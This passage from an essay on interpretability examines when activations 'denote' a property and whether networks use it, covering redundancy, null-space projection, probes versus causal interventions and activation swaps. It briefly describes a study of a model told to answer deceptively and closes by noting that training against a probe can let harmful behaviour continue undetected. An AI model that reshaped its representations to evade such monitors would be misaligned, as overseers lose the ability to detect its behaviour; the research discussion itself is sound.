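It makes more sense to count minimal denotations, which stop denoting the property if any position is removed. Here only the $k$ single neurons are minimal. In the four-input example, five of the eight silhouettes fully denote "$c$ is 1", but only $\{c\}$ and $\{a, b\}$ are minimal, and they share no neuron. The threshold must be above the constant observer's score, because otherwise the empty silhouette denotes the property and is the only minimal denotation. This happens for material advantage on Allen's boards with an F1 threshold of 0.86.

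Minimal denotations can also overlap. Take the neurons $b$ (a random whole number from 0 to 9) and $a = b + y$ from the earlier example, where $y$ is the label, and add a neuron $d = b + 2y$. No single neuron gives an accuracy above 0.60, but any two determine $y$ exactly. With a threshold of 0.9, the minimal denotations are therefore the three pairs $\{a, b\}$, $\{a, d\}$ and $\{b, d\}$. Any two of these pairs share a neuron, but no neuron belongs to all three.

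The number of minimal denotations can be enormous when many neurons are weakly informative. Suppose 20 neurons each match the label on 70 percent of inputs, with independent errors, and half of the inputs have the property. The best observer takes a majority vote:

| Accuracy threshold | Neurons needed | Minimal denotations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 15,504 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 167,960 |
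| 0.98 | more than 20 | 0 |

Nobody could list all the minimal denotations of a large network, but it is fairly easy to find the positions they share. We can test each position by training an observer on all the others. If the observer passes, those other positions contain a minimal denotation. If even the best observer fails, no smaller set without the omitted position can pass either, so that position belongs to every minimal denotation. For Allen's network this takes 384 training runs.

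If the positions found in this way denote the property by themselves, they are its only minimal denotation. Otherwise there are at least two. (The argument assumes that training finds nearly the best observer and that the test set is large enough to detect the effect of one position.)

### Duplicates, copies and split concepts

Training can produce several neurons that respond to nearly the same thing. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, using BERT and XLNet, two early language models with 9,984 neurons each. They recorded every neuron's activations on about 44,000 tokens and grouped neurons whose activations were strongly correlated. They then kept one random neuron from each group and trained classifiers on the remaining neurons for eleven language tasks. They could discard 85 percent of BERT's neurons and 92 percent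 of XLNet's without lowering the average accuracy.

The discarded neurons weren't necessarily duplicates. At the setting that gave these figures, the average correlation between neurons in a group could be as low as 0.3, or 9 percent shared variance. The remaining neurons were enough for these tasks, but a random 15 percent of the network might have been enough too. With a stricter setting, about 95 percent of the groups lay within one layer or two adjacent layers.

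Dalvi and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on single layers. For some word-level tasks, classifiers on up to 11 of BERT's 13 layers each performed within 1 percent of a classifier that read all 13. With a threshold just below that level, a task with 11 such layers has at least 11 disjoint denotations. But on one of the datasets for recognising whether one sentence implies another, no single BERT layer came this close.

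Dalvi and colleagues looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that kept 97 percent of the full performance. In BERT this took 290 neurons for parts of speech, 750 for dividing sentences into phrases and only 10 for judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The last figure is less surprising because they had already fine-tuned BERT on that task, whereas they used the original model for parts of speech and the other word-level tasks.

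They call these sets minimal, although a set taken from the top of a ranking can contain unneeded neurons. They extract only one set per task, but another of their experiments shows that a task can have more than one. Using only BERT's lowest three layers, they found 300 neurons whose accuracy for parts of speech was within 1.3 percentage points of the whole network's, close enough to meet the 97 percent criterion too.

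Many of the denotations in different layers are probably copies. In a transformer's residual stream, each layer adds an update $u_\ell$ to what is already there, so for any observer weights $w$,

$$w \cdot h_\ell = w \cdot h_{\ell-1} + w \cdot u_\ell$$

If the update adds nothing in the direction $w$, the observer gets the same score from both layers. The two layers are disjoint silhouettes, but the network computed the property only once. To test for this, a researcher can apply the observer from one layer to the other without retraining it. If it works nearly as well, the second denotation is probably a copy. (If it doesn't, the later layer may still contain the same information in a different form. BERT also rescales the sum at every layer, which makes its copies less exact.)

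A concept can also be split into parts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences from an artificial grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how important each sparse autoencoder feature was for predicting each concept. If $R_{ij}$ is the share of feature $i$ in the prediction of concept $j$, the concept's completeness is

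$$C_j = 1 + \sum_i R_{ij}\log R_{ij}$$

Completeness, calculated with the number of features as the base of the logarithm, is 1 if only one feature contributes and 0 if all features contribute equally. Completeness was low, though most features were important for only one concept. The models' original activations separated the concepts less well.

Completeness can be low either because the features duplicate each other or because they carry different parts of the concept. Mueller and colleagues also trained probes on small numbers of features, and performance generally stopped improving at about ten. If the ten were exact duplicates, performance would have stopped improving after the first, so they must carry different information. For example, one might respond to positive reviews and another to positive news. A high threshold might require all ten together, so this is evidence of one denotation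 spread across ten features rather than ten separate denotations.

Sometimes a property has several denotations only because its label has more than two classes. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, train linear probes that choose among $C$ classes and describe each concept by $C - 1$ directions, which are enough because only the differences between the class scores affect the answer. Part of speech gets 15 directions because the probe distinguishes 16 classes, whereas a yes-or-no property such as "is a noun" would get one.

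### One silhouette with several properties

Suppose a silhouette's activations divide the inputs into $m$ groups, with identical activations within each group. An unrestricted observer can answer yes for any selection of these groups, so the silhouette fully denotes $2^m$ properties. In the four-input example, $\{a, b\}$ distinguishes all four inputs, so it fully denotes all 16 properties. This is why Allen separates what activations represent from what they merely entail. For example, activations that encode an agent's whole environment entail which paths are open to the agent, even if no group of neurons represents those paths explicitly.

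With linear observers the number is much smaller, but two properties can still share nearly the same direction. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two lists of 512 numbers for each cell. On Sudoku, they trained separate linear probes to predict whether a cell's current digit is repeated in its row, its column or its 3 × 3 box. At the last step, the probes were right 87 to 88 percent of the time, and the cosine between their weight lists averaged about 0.95. (The cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

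Rodrigues and Kang suggest that the probes decode a shared "constraint violation" direction. However, a wrong digit often breaks several rules at once, so the three sets of labels may largely coincide. If they do, the probes would have similar weights regardless of how the network represented the rules. Training and testing the probes on cells that break exactly one rule would help separate the two explanations.

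Methods that look for groups of neurons can hide this kind of sharing. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) divides a language model's neurons into groups that are repeatedly important for the same predictions. Each division assigns a neuron to only one group, although it may take part in several mechanisms. The paper repeats the division at six levels of detail and pools the groups, which allows some overlap.

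### Counting directions by removing them

A common way to look for further linear denotations is to remove the one already found. The researcher trains a linear observer, scales its weights to a list $\hat w$ of length 1, and subtracts from every input's activations their component in that direction:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

The researcher removes the activations' component along the observer's direction, which is called projecting out the direction. The observer's score is then the same for every input. The researcher trains a new observer on the changed activations, projects out its direction too, and repeats this until new observers do no better than chance on test data. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the repeated version in 2020 as iterative null-space projection, a way of removing protected attributes such as gender from representations.

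The number of rounds can differ from the number of denotations. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation $x$, which reveals the property. Each neuron alone is a minimal denotation, so there are two. A squared penalty gives identical neurons equal weight, so projecting out the direction leaves both activations at zero, and there is only one round. With an absolute-value penalty, the observer may use only the first neuron, in which case the second remains and there are two rounds.

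Even when a linear observer fails after the last removal, the activations may still contain the property. Take the neurons $b$ and $a = b + y$ from before. The best linear observer computes $a - b$, which equals $y$. After we project out this direction, both activations become $b + y/2$, and a linear observer is right only 55 percent of the time. But $b$ is a whole number, so an observer that checks whether the activation is whole is right every time.

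The count therefore depends on the observer, the penalty and the threshold. It counts the perpendicular directions that one training procedure found in succession, and each direction may use every neuron in the layer. To count disjoint silhouettes instead, a researcher can delete the positions of each denotation found and search the rest. The result is only a lower bound. If the minimal denotations are $\{a, b\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{c, d\}$, a researcher who finds $\{b, c\}$ first will delete $b$ and $c$ and find no others, although $\{a, b\}$ and $\{c, d\}$ are disjoint.

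Claims that a concept has a single direction are often not about which activations denote it. For example, "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (Arditi et al., 2024) is a claim about the model's behaviour. Even if it is true, there could be several directions from which an observer could predict a refusal.

### Probes that disagree about the direction

Training the same kind of probe twice on the same network can give different directions. Rodrigues and Kang repeated their training with five random seeds. For the Sudoku properties, probes for the same property had an average cosine of about 0.71 across seeds, far above the average absolute cosine of 0.035 expected for random directions. Still, a row probe resembled the column probe from its own run more than it resembled the row probe from another run.

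Differences between runs can inflate the count from iterative removal. Suppose every run returns the same underlying direction plus an independent error. A cosine of 0.71 between runs then gives each run's direction a cosine of $\sqrt{0.71} \approx 0.84$ with the underlying one. Projecting out one run's direction would leave $\sqrt{1 - 0.71} \approx 0.54$ of the underlying direction's length, so the next observer might well pass, and the researcher would count a second direction that doesn't exist.

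The agreement was much lower for some properties of mazes. These are results for one of the network's two lists at the last step:

| Property of a maze cell | Probe accuracy | Cosine between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Is a wall | 100.0% | 0.79 |
| Is on the shortest path | 98.6% | 0.77 |
| Is a junction | 77.8% | 0.07 |
| Is within five steps of the start | 83.0% | 0.06 |
| Is a dead end | 83.5% | 0.02 |

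Rodrigues and Kang conclude that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee a reproducible direction. This is right in general, but the last three rows are weak evidence for it. In a 30 × 30 maze, at most 61 of the 900 cells can be within five steps of the start. If the test cells were a random sample, always answering no would be right at least 93 percent of the time, compared with the probe's 83 percent. Rodrigues and Kang don't report base rates for these tests. Their main probes for the same property and list were 97.9 percent accurate, so the probes used to compare directions may have learned the property badly.

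Even reliable probes with perpendicular weights can be reading the same thing. With two identical neurons, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 but give identical scores. It is better to compare the scores themselves. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how they vary together, the correlation between the scores of two observers is

$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

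The correlation between scores is 1 for the two identical neurons. Low correlation between the scores of two accurate observers would be much stronger evidence of separate denotations than a low cosine.

### All 64 subsets of six neurons

When a group of neurons is small enough, researchers can test every subset. Shilov and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B with six neurons, each in a different layer, that make the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They measured each subset's effect on the model's output and did not train observers, so this isn't a test of denotation, but the same questions arise about which subsets are enough and what those subsets have in common.

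The researchers chose 100 prompts on which the group as a whole had already passed their tests. In the six layers, they set the other neurons of the MLP blocks to zero, apart from four that are important for a large share of all prompts. They then kept each of the 64 subsets of the six neurons in turn and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. I've labelled each neuron by its layer:

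| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Elsewhere in the study, Shilov and colleagues count a group as sufficient if the divergence is at most 0.2. By that standard, the neurons in layers 5 and 14 are sufficient together but not alone, so they form a minimal sufficient set. The pair in layers 5 and 12 is borderline. Any five neurons are also sufficient, so no neuron belongs to every minimal set. The neuron in layer 14 has by far the strongest effect alone, but it adds little when the others are present.

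Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", but not all their groups work this way. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, the other six couldn't compensate for the removal of one neuron in layer 23, which raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Positions that denote a property only in some situations

So far, the same positions have carried the property for every input. But Allen imagines a network that plays *Pac-Man*, in which a group of neurons tracks the distance to each ghost while the ghosts chase Pac-Man. When Pac-Man chases the ghosts instead, the same neurons join other groups and do something else.

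Here is a simple version with invented numbers. The ghosts are chasing in 70 percent of game states, and the property is "a ghost is near", which holds half of the time in both modes. Neuron $p$ is active exactly when a ghost is near while the ghosts are chasing, and is random otherwise. Neuron $q$ does the same while Pac-Man is chasing. A third neuron $m$ indicates the mode. These are the accuracies of the best observers of any kind:

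| Silhouette | All states | Ghosts chasing | Pac-Man chasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{p\}$ | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| $\{q\}$ | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| $\{p, q\}$ | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $\{p, q, m\}$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.9, neither $p$ nor $q$ denotes the property on the full dataset, although each tracks it perfectly in one mode. The pair doesn't denote it either, because when $p$ and $q$ disagree, their values don't determine which is correct. Adding $m$ solves this for an MLP observer. The best linear observer of all three reaches only 0.925, because it can't switch between $p$ and $q$.

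Definition 2.1 can handle such cases if the researcher restricts the dataset. A context $K$ is a set of inputs, and a silhouette denotes a property in $K$ if it denotes the property on the inputs in $K$. In the example, $\{p\}$ fully denotes "a ghost is near" in the context "the ghosts are chasing".

Researchers have to choose the context without looking at the observer's answers. Otherwise they could select the inputs for which a random neuron happens to match the label, and that neuron would denote the property perfectly. Splitting the data leaves fewer examples in each context and can change the base rate, so each context needs its own constant observer and estimate of sampling error.

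Splitting can also show that an observer detects only the context, as with the one that predicted a patch's success from where the patch came in the reasoning.

Real language models show hints of such context dependence. In OpenCoder, the neurons that respond most to `for` in a Python loop overlap only partly with those that respond most to `for` in a comprehension. In Llama, removing the six neurons for "an" changes most predictions but has little effect in common expressions such as "to give you an example", where other parts of the model are evidently enough. A researcher could therefore conclude that the six neurons don't matter or that they are indispensable, depending on whether the tests used only common expressions or only unusual sentences.

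### Is there one true denotation?

Allen's definition allows a property to have several denotations. In the example with 20 weakly informative neurons, singling out any nine would be arbitrary. The phrase "the neurons that denote check" is therefore misleading unless someone has shown that there is only one minimal denotation, and that result would also depend on the threshold, the kind of observer and the set of inputs.

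One could reply that copies shouldn't count separately. If a layer merely passes on a value from the layer before, the network seems to have one representation in two places. A researcher can test for copies by comparing the errors of observers trained on different silhouettes. Suppose two observers are each right on 90 percent of inputs. If they read copies of the same signal, they should almost always agree and be wrong about the same inputs. If their errors are independent, they agree on only 82 percent.

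This test can fail when two observers make the same mistakes for another reason, such as wrong labels or a few unusually hard inputs. It also doesn't give a clear answer for intermediate cases, such as two groups of neurons that share half of their information. And if both observers are nearly perfect, they make too few errors to compare.

Choosing the smallest denotation may not single one out, because many may be the same size. The smallest may also be a late copy of something the network computed elsewhere. Choosing the denotation the network uses would be more informative, but that requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

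When a property has several denotations, a researcher also can't conclude from deleting one that the information is gone. Allen suggests using observers to check whether a model that assesses loan applications has picked up an applicant's race or gender from other data. If a developer finds ten neurons that denote gender and removes them, an observer trained on those ten will no longer detect gender, but another observer may detect it from the remaining neurons. To check whether the information is gone, the developer has to train a new observer on all the remaining neurons.

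## Whether the network uses the property its activations denote

Even if an observer can still detect gender after such a deletion, gender may have no effect on who gets a loan. Three claims need separate evidence:

- An observer can predict an applicant's gender from the lending model's activations.
- Changing those activations changes the model's decisions.
- The decisions change because the activations carry information about gender, and not because the change disturbed something else.

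Denotation concerns only the observer's predictions. Definition 2.1 does not include the object model's output, so a silhouette can denote a property that does not affect what the network does.

### The loan example

In Allen's loan example, the lender removes gender and race from the applications before training but keeps the original records, so the lender can train an observer to predict gender from the model's activations. If the observer performs well, Allen infers that the model "has indeed learned to discriminate by proxy", meaning by using other details that correlate with gender.

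This doesn't follow, because the model may carry the information and ignore it. Here is an invented pair of lending models with identical activations. In both, neuron $r$ measures the ability to repay, and neuron $g$ is 1 for women and −1 for men. Model A computes the score $2r$, model B computes $2r - g$, and each approves applicants with a score above zero. These are the results for a woman with $r = 0.3$:

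| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Her own activations | 0.6, approved | −0.4, rejected |
| The same, but with $g$ changed to −1 | 0.6, approved | 1.6, approved |

Any observer performs equally well on both models because it reads the same activations in each. Only model B treats women differently from men with the same ability to repay, and changing $g$ reveals this.

Real models seldom have a neuron like $g$, and $r$ may itself be related to gender. Suppose half of the applicants are men, and $r$ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 around 0.5 for men and −0.5 for women, because the men in the data earn more. An observer that reads only $r$ then predicts gender with an accuracy of 0.69. Setting $r$ to zero changes model A's decisions drastically, since every score becomes 0 and nobody gets a loan. But the model has lost its information about the ability to repay,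 so this isn't evidence that it was using gender. (Model A approves 69 percent of men and 31 percent of women. Whether that counts as discrimination is a legal and moral question that a test of activations can't answer.)

A better test holds the ability to repay fixed by pairing women with men who have the same income, debts and repayment history, then comparing the model's decisions. If the decisions differ systematically, the model responds to something else that correlates with gender. To test whether particular activations are responsible, the lender can replace their values for each woman with those for her male counterpart and see whether the model's decision about her moves towards its decision about him. Doing the same with pairs of women shows how often decisions change for other reasons.

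### Properties that are useless for the task

Networks can carry information that doesn't help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained recurrent networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of pairs with verbs in any tense.

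An observer predicted tense about equally well from both. For one type of network, its accuracy was 82.79 percent when tense was useless and 82.93 percent in the comparison. Always giving the same answer would score 50 percent. The observer's training and test data had different verbs, so it couldn't have memorised each verb's tense. The automatic method for selecting past-tense pairs let through a few present-tense verbs, but these are unlikely to explain such similar results.

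Much of the information about tense came from pretrained word embeddings. When the networks started with random embeddings instead, the accuracies fell to 63.07 and 63.75 percent. Even then, they were almost the same whether or not tense could help.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. Observers could detect the *c* well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. The observers did worse on networks with fewer units, even though those networks performed the task just as well. This suggests that a network may keep useless information because it has room for it.

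In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) also report the reverse in image transformers that count objects. These networks divide a picture into patches and collect the information for the answer at a separate summary position. In the middle layers, the activations for patches with objects affected the answer, but linear probes could barely recover the count from them. In the last layers, probes could recover the count from the patch activations, but changing those activations no longer affected the answer. Plausibly, each patch contributes local information before the network has computed the total, and the summary position no longer takes in information from the patches by the last layers. A researcher who looked for the count where probes recover it best would therefore choose last-layer patch activations, which don't affect the answer.

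### Zeroing neurons and removing directions

To test whether the network uses the property, researchers run an input through the network and record the output. They then run the same input again, change some activations partway through, let the later layers compute from the changed values, and compare the two outputs.

The simplest change is to set the chosen neurons to zero. Suppose a neuron's activation $a$ is 7 for inputs with a property and 5 for the others, each half of the time, and the next layer computes $2a - 12$. The result is normally 2 or −2. Setting $a$ to zero makes it −12 for every input, a value that the later layers never received in training, and this alone may make the output wrong. Replacing $a$ with its average, 6, gives 0, which also removes the information but is much closer to the normal values.

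This still removes everything else the neuron carries. Researchers therefore check whether changing other neurons does as much damage, though randomly chosen neurons can be too weak a comparison, as in Wilam's test on Python constructs.

A researcher can remove the direction that a linear observer reads, rather than whole neurons, by projecting it out as in the search for further denotations. This leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. But if another property varies along the same direction, the network loses information about that property too, as model A did with $r$.

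Redundant copies can instead make a property look unused. Suppose two neurons are each active exactly when an input has the property, and the next layer's output depends only on whether at least one is active. Removing one neuron then has no effect unless the other is removed too. The six neurons that make Llama continue "an" with a suitable word behave much like this, since any five are enough.

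The remedy is to remove every copy of the property that an observer can find, but this also removes more unrelated information. Finding no effect is therefore convincing evidence that the network doesn't use the property only if no copy remains. An effect could come from losing the unrelated information, so it is convincing evidence that the network uses the property only if little else was removed.

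### Swapping activations between inputs

A swap inserts activations from one input into the run for another, so the network gets values that occur naturally. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this along single directions in Llama-2-7B. (Cameron Allen is not the author of Definition 2.1.) They gave the model prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and measured which decade it predicted. Let $a_{\text{base}}$ be the activations for someone born in the 1920s, $a_{\text{source}}$ those for someone born in the 1980s, and $v$ a direction of length 1. The new activations are

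$$a_{\text{base}} + (v\cdot a_{\text{source}} - v\cdot a_{\text{base}})\,v$$

If the model uses $v$ for the birth year, its prediction should move from the 1920s towards the 1980s.

Emneby and colleagues compared three directions. One came from an ordinary linear observer that predicts the birth year with the smallest squared error. Another came from an observer with an added penalty on squared weights. The last came from Distributed Alignment Search, which ignores prediction and trains the direction to make the swaps work. Predictions were on a scale where the birth years have a variance of 1:

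| Direction | Squared error of birth year predictions | Typical error after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Observer without a penalty | 0.07 | 3.7 decades |
| Observer with a penalty | 0.25 | 2.7 decades |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 2.5 decades |

(The last column is the square root of the published squared error.) The observer without a penalty predicted best on its training data, but swapping along its direction did no better than leaving the activations unchanged. The other two directions moved the model's answer part of the way.

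The failure comes from how the observer sets its weights. For each direction $i$ along which the activations vary independently, the weight is

$$w_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_i}{\sigma_i^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_i$ is the covariance with the birth year, $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of the activations, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty and $n$ the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 0.8, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.2 and 10. The observer therefore points almost entirely along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, and a swap there changes almost nothing. With $\lambda/n = 1.25$, as in the Llama experiment, the weights are 0.15 and 0.0008.

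So if a swap along an observer's direction has no effect, the network may still use the property along another direction. Testing the observer on new data doesn't always reveal this problem. It did for Llama, where the unpenalised observer's error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the penalised observer. But in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the unpenalised observer predicted about ten times better on new data too, yet changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect.

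*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) warns that a swap can also succeed for the wrong reason. In an invented example, neurons $p$ and $r$ are both 1 for inputs with a property and 0 for the others, and neuron $q$ is always 0. The output is $r + 2q$, so the network doesn't use $p$. Suppose we swap along the direction that weights $p$ and $q$ equally, from an input with the property to one without it. Both $p$ and $q$ become 0.5, and the output becomes 1, the same as for inputs with the property, but only because the swap activated $q$, which is never active on real inputs. Swapping either $p$ or $q$ alone changes nothing.

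Emneby and colleagues argue that they limit this risk by copying values that the source input really has. The protection is incomplete, because the swap in this example also copies the source's value along the chosen direction, yet it produces a combination of $p$ and $q$ that never occurs.

### Parts that matter only to the observer

An observer can depend on parts of the network that have little to do with its answer. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which features contributed to a linear probe's score and which contributed to the model's next token. The features came from transcoders, networks that imitate a model's MLP layers with a large number of features, few of them active at once. They then removed the features found in only one of the two sets, or in both. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

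| Features removed | Toxicity score | Top token changed | Truthfulness score | Top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | | 41.9 | |
| Only the probe's | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only the next token's | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Shared by both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the probe's own features cut the probe's score by more than half but never changed the model's top token. The paper's introduction illustrates how this could happen. If a text quotes a toxic message from a harassment report, the model has to process the insult but may continue with the harmless word "removed".

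The table doesn't fully support Palit and colleagues' conclusion that recognising a concept and producing an answer use separate mechanisms. Removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score even more than removing the probe's own features did, and nearly eliminated the truthfulness score. The feature selection also partly guarantees the result, because it excludes features that contributed to the next token. Even when the top token stays the same, its probability or the tokens after it may change.

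In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied a probe direction that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the whole direction changed 18.1 percent of the answers. They then broke the activations down into sparse autoencoder features and removed 16 at a time. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed 6.1 percent of answers, while removing random features as a control changed 0.8 percent. Removing features that ranked highly both for the probe and for their estimated influence on the answer changed 12.1 percent.

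The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes weren't due to a general breakdown. However, the shared features had a smaller advantage on statements not used to select them, where 12.2 percent of answers changed, against 8.5 percent for features that mattered only to the probe. In one test of the shared features, 86 of 90 changes were from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign of real control over the answer, but a push towards "False" regardless of the statement could produce the same pattern. The experiment shows that these features affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they do so by indicating truth.

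Good probes don't predict whether such interventions will work. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports informative probes in both Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle text and images. Intervening along a single direction had an effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B, but the effect in BAGEL, −7.3 points, was not distinguishable from zero. Antverg and Belinkov likewise found that the neurons with the most influence on a model's choice of words weren't the best ones for probing.

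### The argument from causality

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often draw stronger conclusions than their experiments allow. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three levels. Suppose the question is why a language model refuses some requests:

- Association: do certain activations predict refusal? A probe can answer this.
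- Intervention: does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? This requires an experiment on the network.
- Counterfactual: on a particular request that the model answered, would a certain change have made it refuse?

Activations that predict refusal may not cause it, since both may result from something an earlier layer detected. If changing the activations along a direction changes whether the model refuses, that shows only that the change is enough to affect the output. Other parts of the network may be able to produce the same effect, and the direction may mix several concepts, so a direction that controls refusal isn't necessarily how the model represents refusal.

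Joshi and colleagues rated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. How strong a claim seems depends on how one reads ordinary verbs such as "encodes", which may mean only that a probe can recover a property or may suggest that the network uses it.

They also regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for a network in one respect, because a researcher can run the same loan application twice, with and without a change to the activations, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both treatments at the same moment. The researcher then knows the result of the change, but not whether the change corresponds to "the same applicant, but a man", because men and women in the data also differ in other ways.

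### Features of the activations or of the model

In 2025, Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* objected more generally that methods that study activations without looking at what later layers do with them may find "features of the activations" rather than "features of the model". The objection is aimed mainly at sparse autoencoders and other methods that break activations into parts without using labels, but it also applies to probes.

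One reason activations can show a property the network doesn't use is that they inherit patterns from the data. Suppose a network receives two numbers that, plotted against each other, always lie on a complicated curve, but it treats them as unrelated. The curve will be visible in the activations even though the network never uses it.

Another reason is that computing something leaves by-products. Apollo Research gives the example of ten ReLU neurons that together approximate $x^2$. The next layer reads only one weighted sum of the ten activations, so the other nine independent directions don't matter to it. A smaller case shows what this means for probing. Two neurons can compute the absolute value of $x$ exactly:

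$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

A linear observer can subtract the second activation from the first and recover $x$, including its sign, so the two neurons fully denote "$x$ is positive". But the output is the same for 3 and −3, so it can't depend on the sign, and swapping the activations of 3 and −3 leaves it unchanged.

Apollo Research proposes using information from later layers, such as gradients, which measure how much a small change in each activation would change the output. In the example, the gradient identifies the one sum that matters. A reader replied that these are specific ways to misread activations and don't justify giving up on them, because a layer's activations contain everything the network needs for its prediction. This is fair for a layer that all the information must pass through, but it only guarantees that the relevant information is somewhere in the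 layer, and a probe doesn't separate it from the rest.

Barez and colleagues do not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a network produces its outputs.

### When prediction is enough

Many people who use observers don't need such an explanation. A company that wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks needs a detector that catches them with few false alarms, whether or not the language model uses the same activations to write its answer. Ravichander and colleagues similarly note that when someone reuses a network's activations for another task, only the information in them matters, however it got there.

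Joshi and colleagues discuss a broader version of this view, which they attribute to Nanda and others, that researchers should judge a method by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. They object that success on one set of inputs doesn't guarantee success on others, and point to the poor results of sparse autoencoder probes on unfamiliar texts. But in that study, by Kantamneni and colleagues, ordinary logistic regression often did better on the same texts, though there was no evidence that the model used the information the regression detected either. Testing a detector on new kinds of input gives more direct evidence of its reliability than an intervention does. Even a direction that the network uses may stop indicating the property when the inputs change.

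The reply fails when the claim concerns the model's behaviour. A probe may correctly detect toxic language in the harassment report, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model is about to write something toxic. Similarly, an accurate gender observer doesn't prove that a lender's model discriminates.

It also fails when someone wants to change the network. Removing the direction an observer reads may damage other abilities or have no effect, as with the birth-year observer without a penalty.

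Detection becomes less reliable if further training rewards the network for a low score from the observer. If the network doesn't use the information that the observer reads, it can lose that information without getting any worse at its task, and the harmful behaviour could then continue undetected by the observer. Losing information that the network does use would make it worse at its task, although training may still change that information into a form that the observer can't read.
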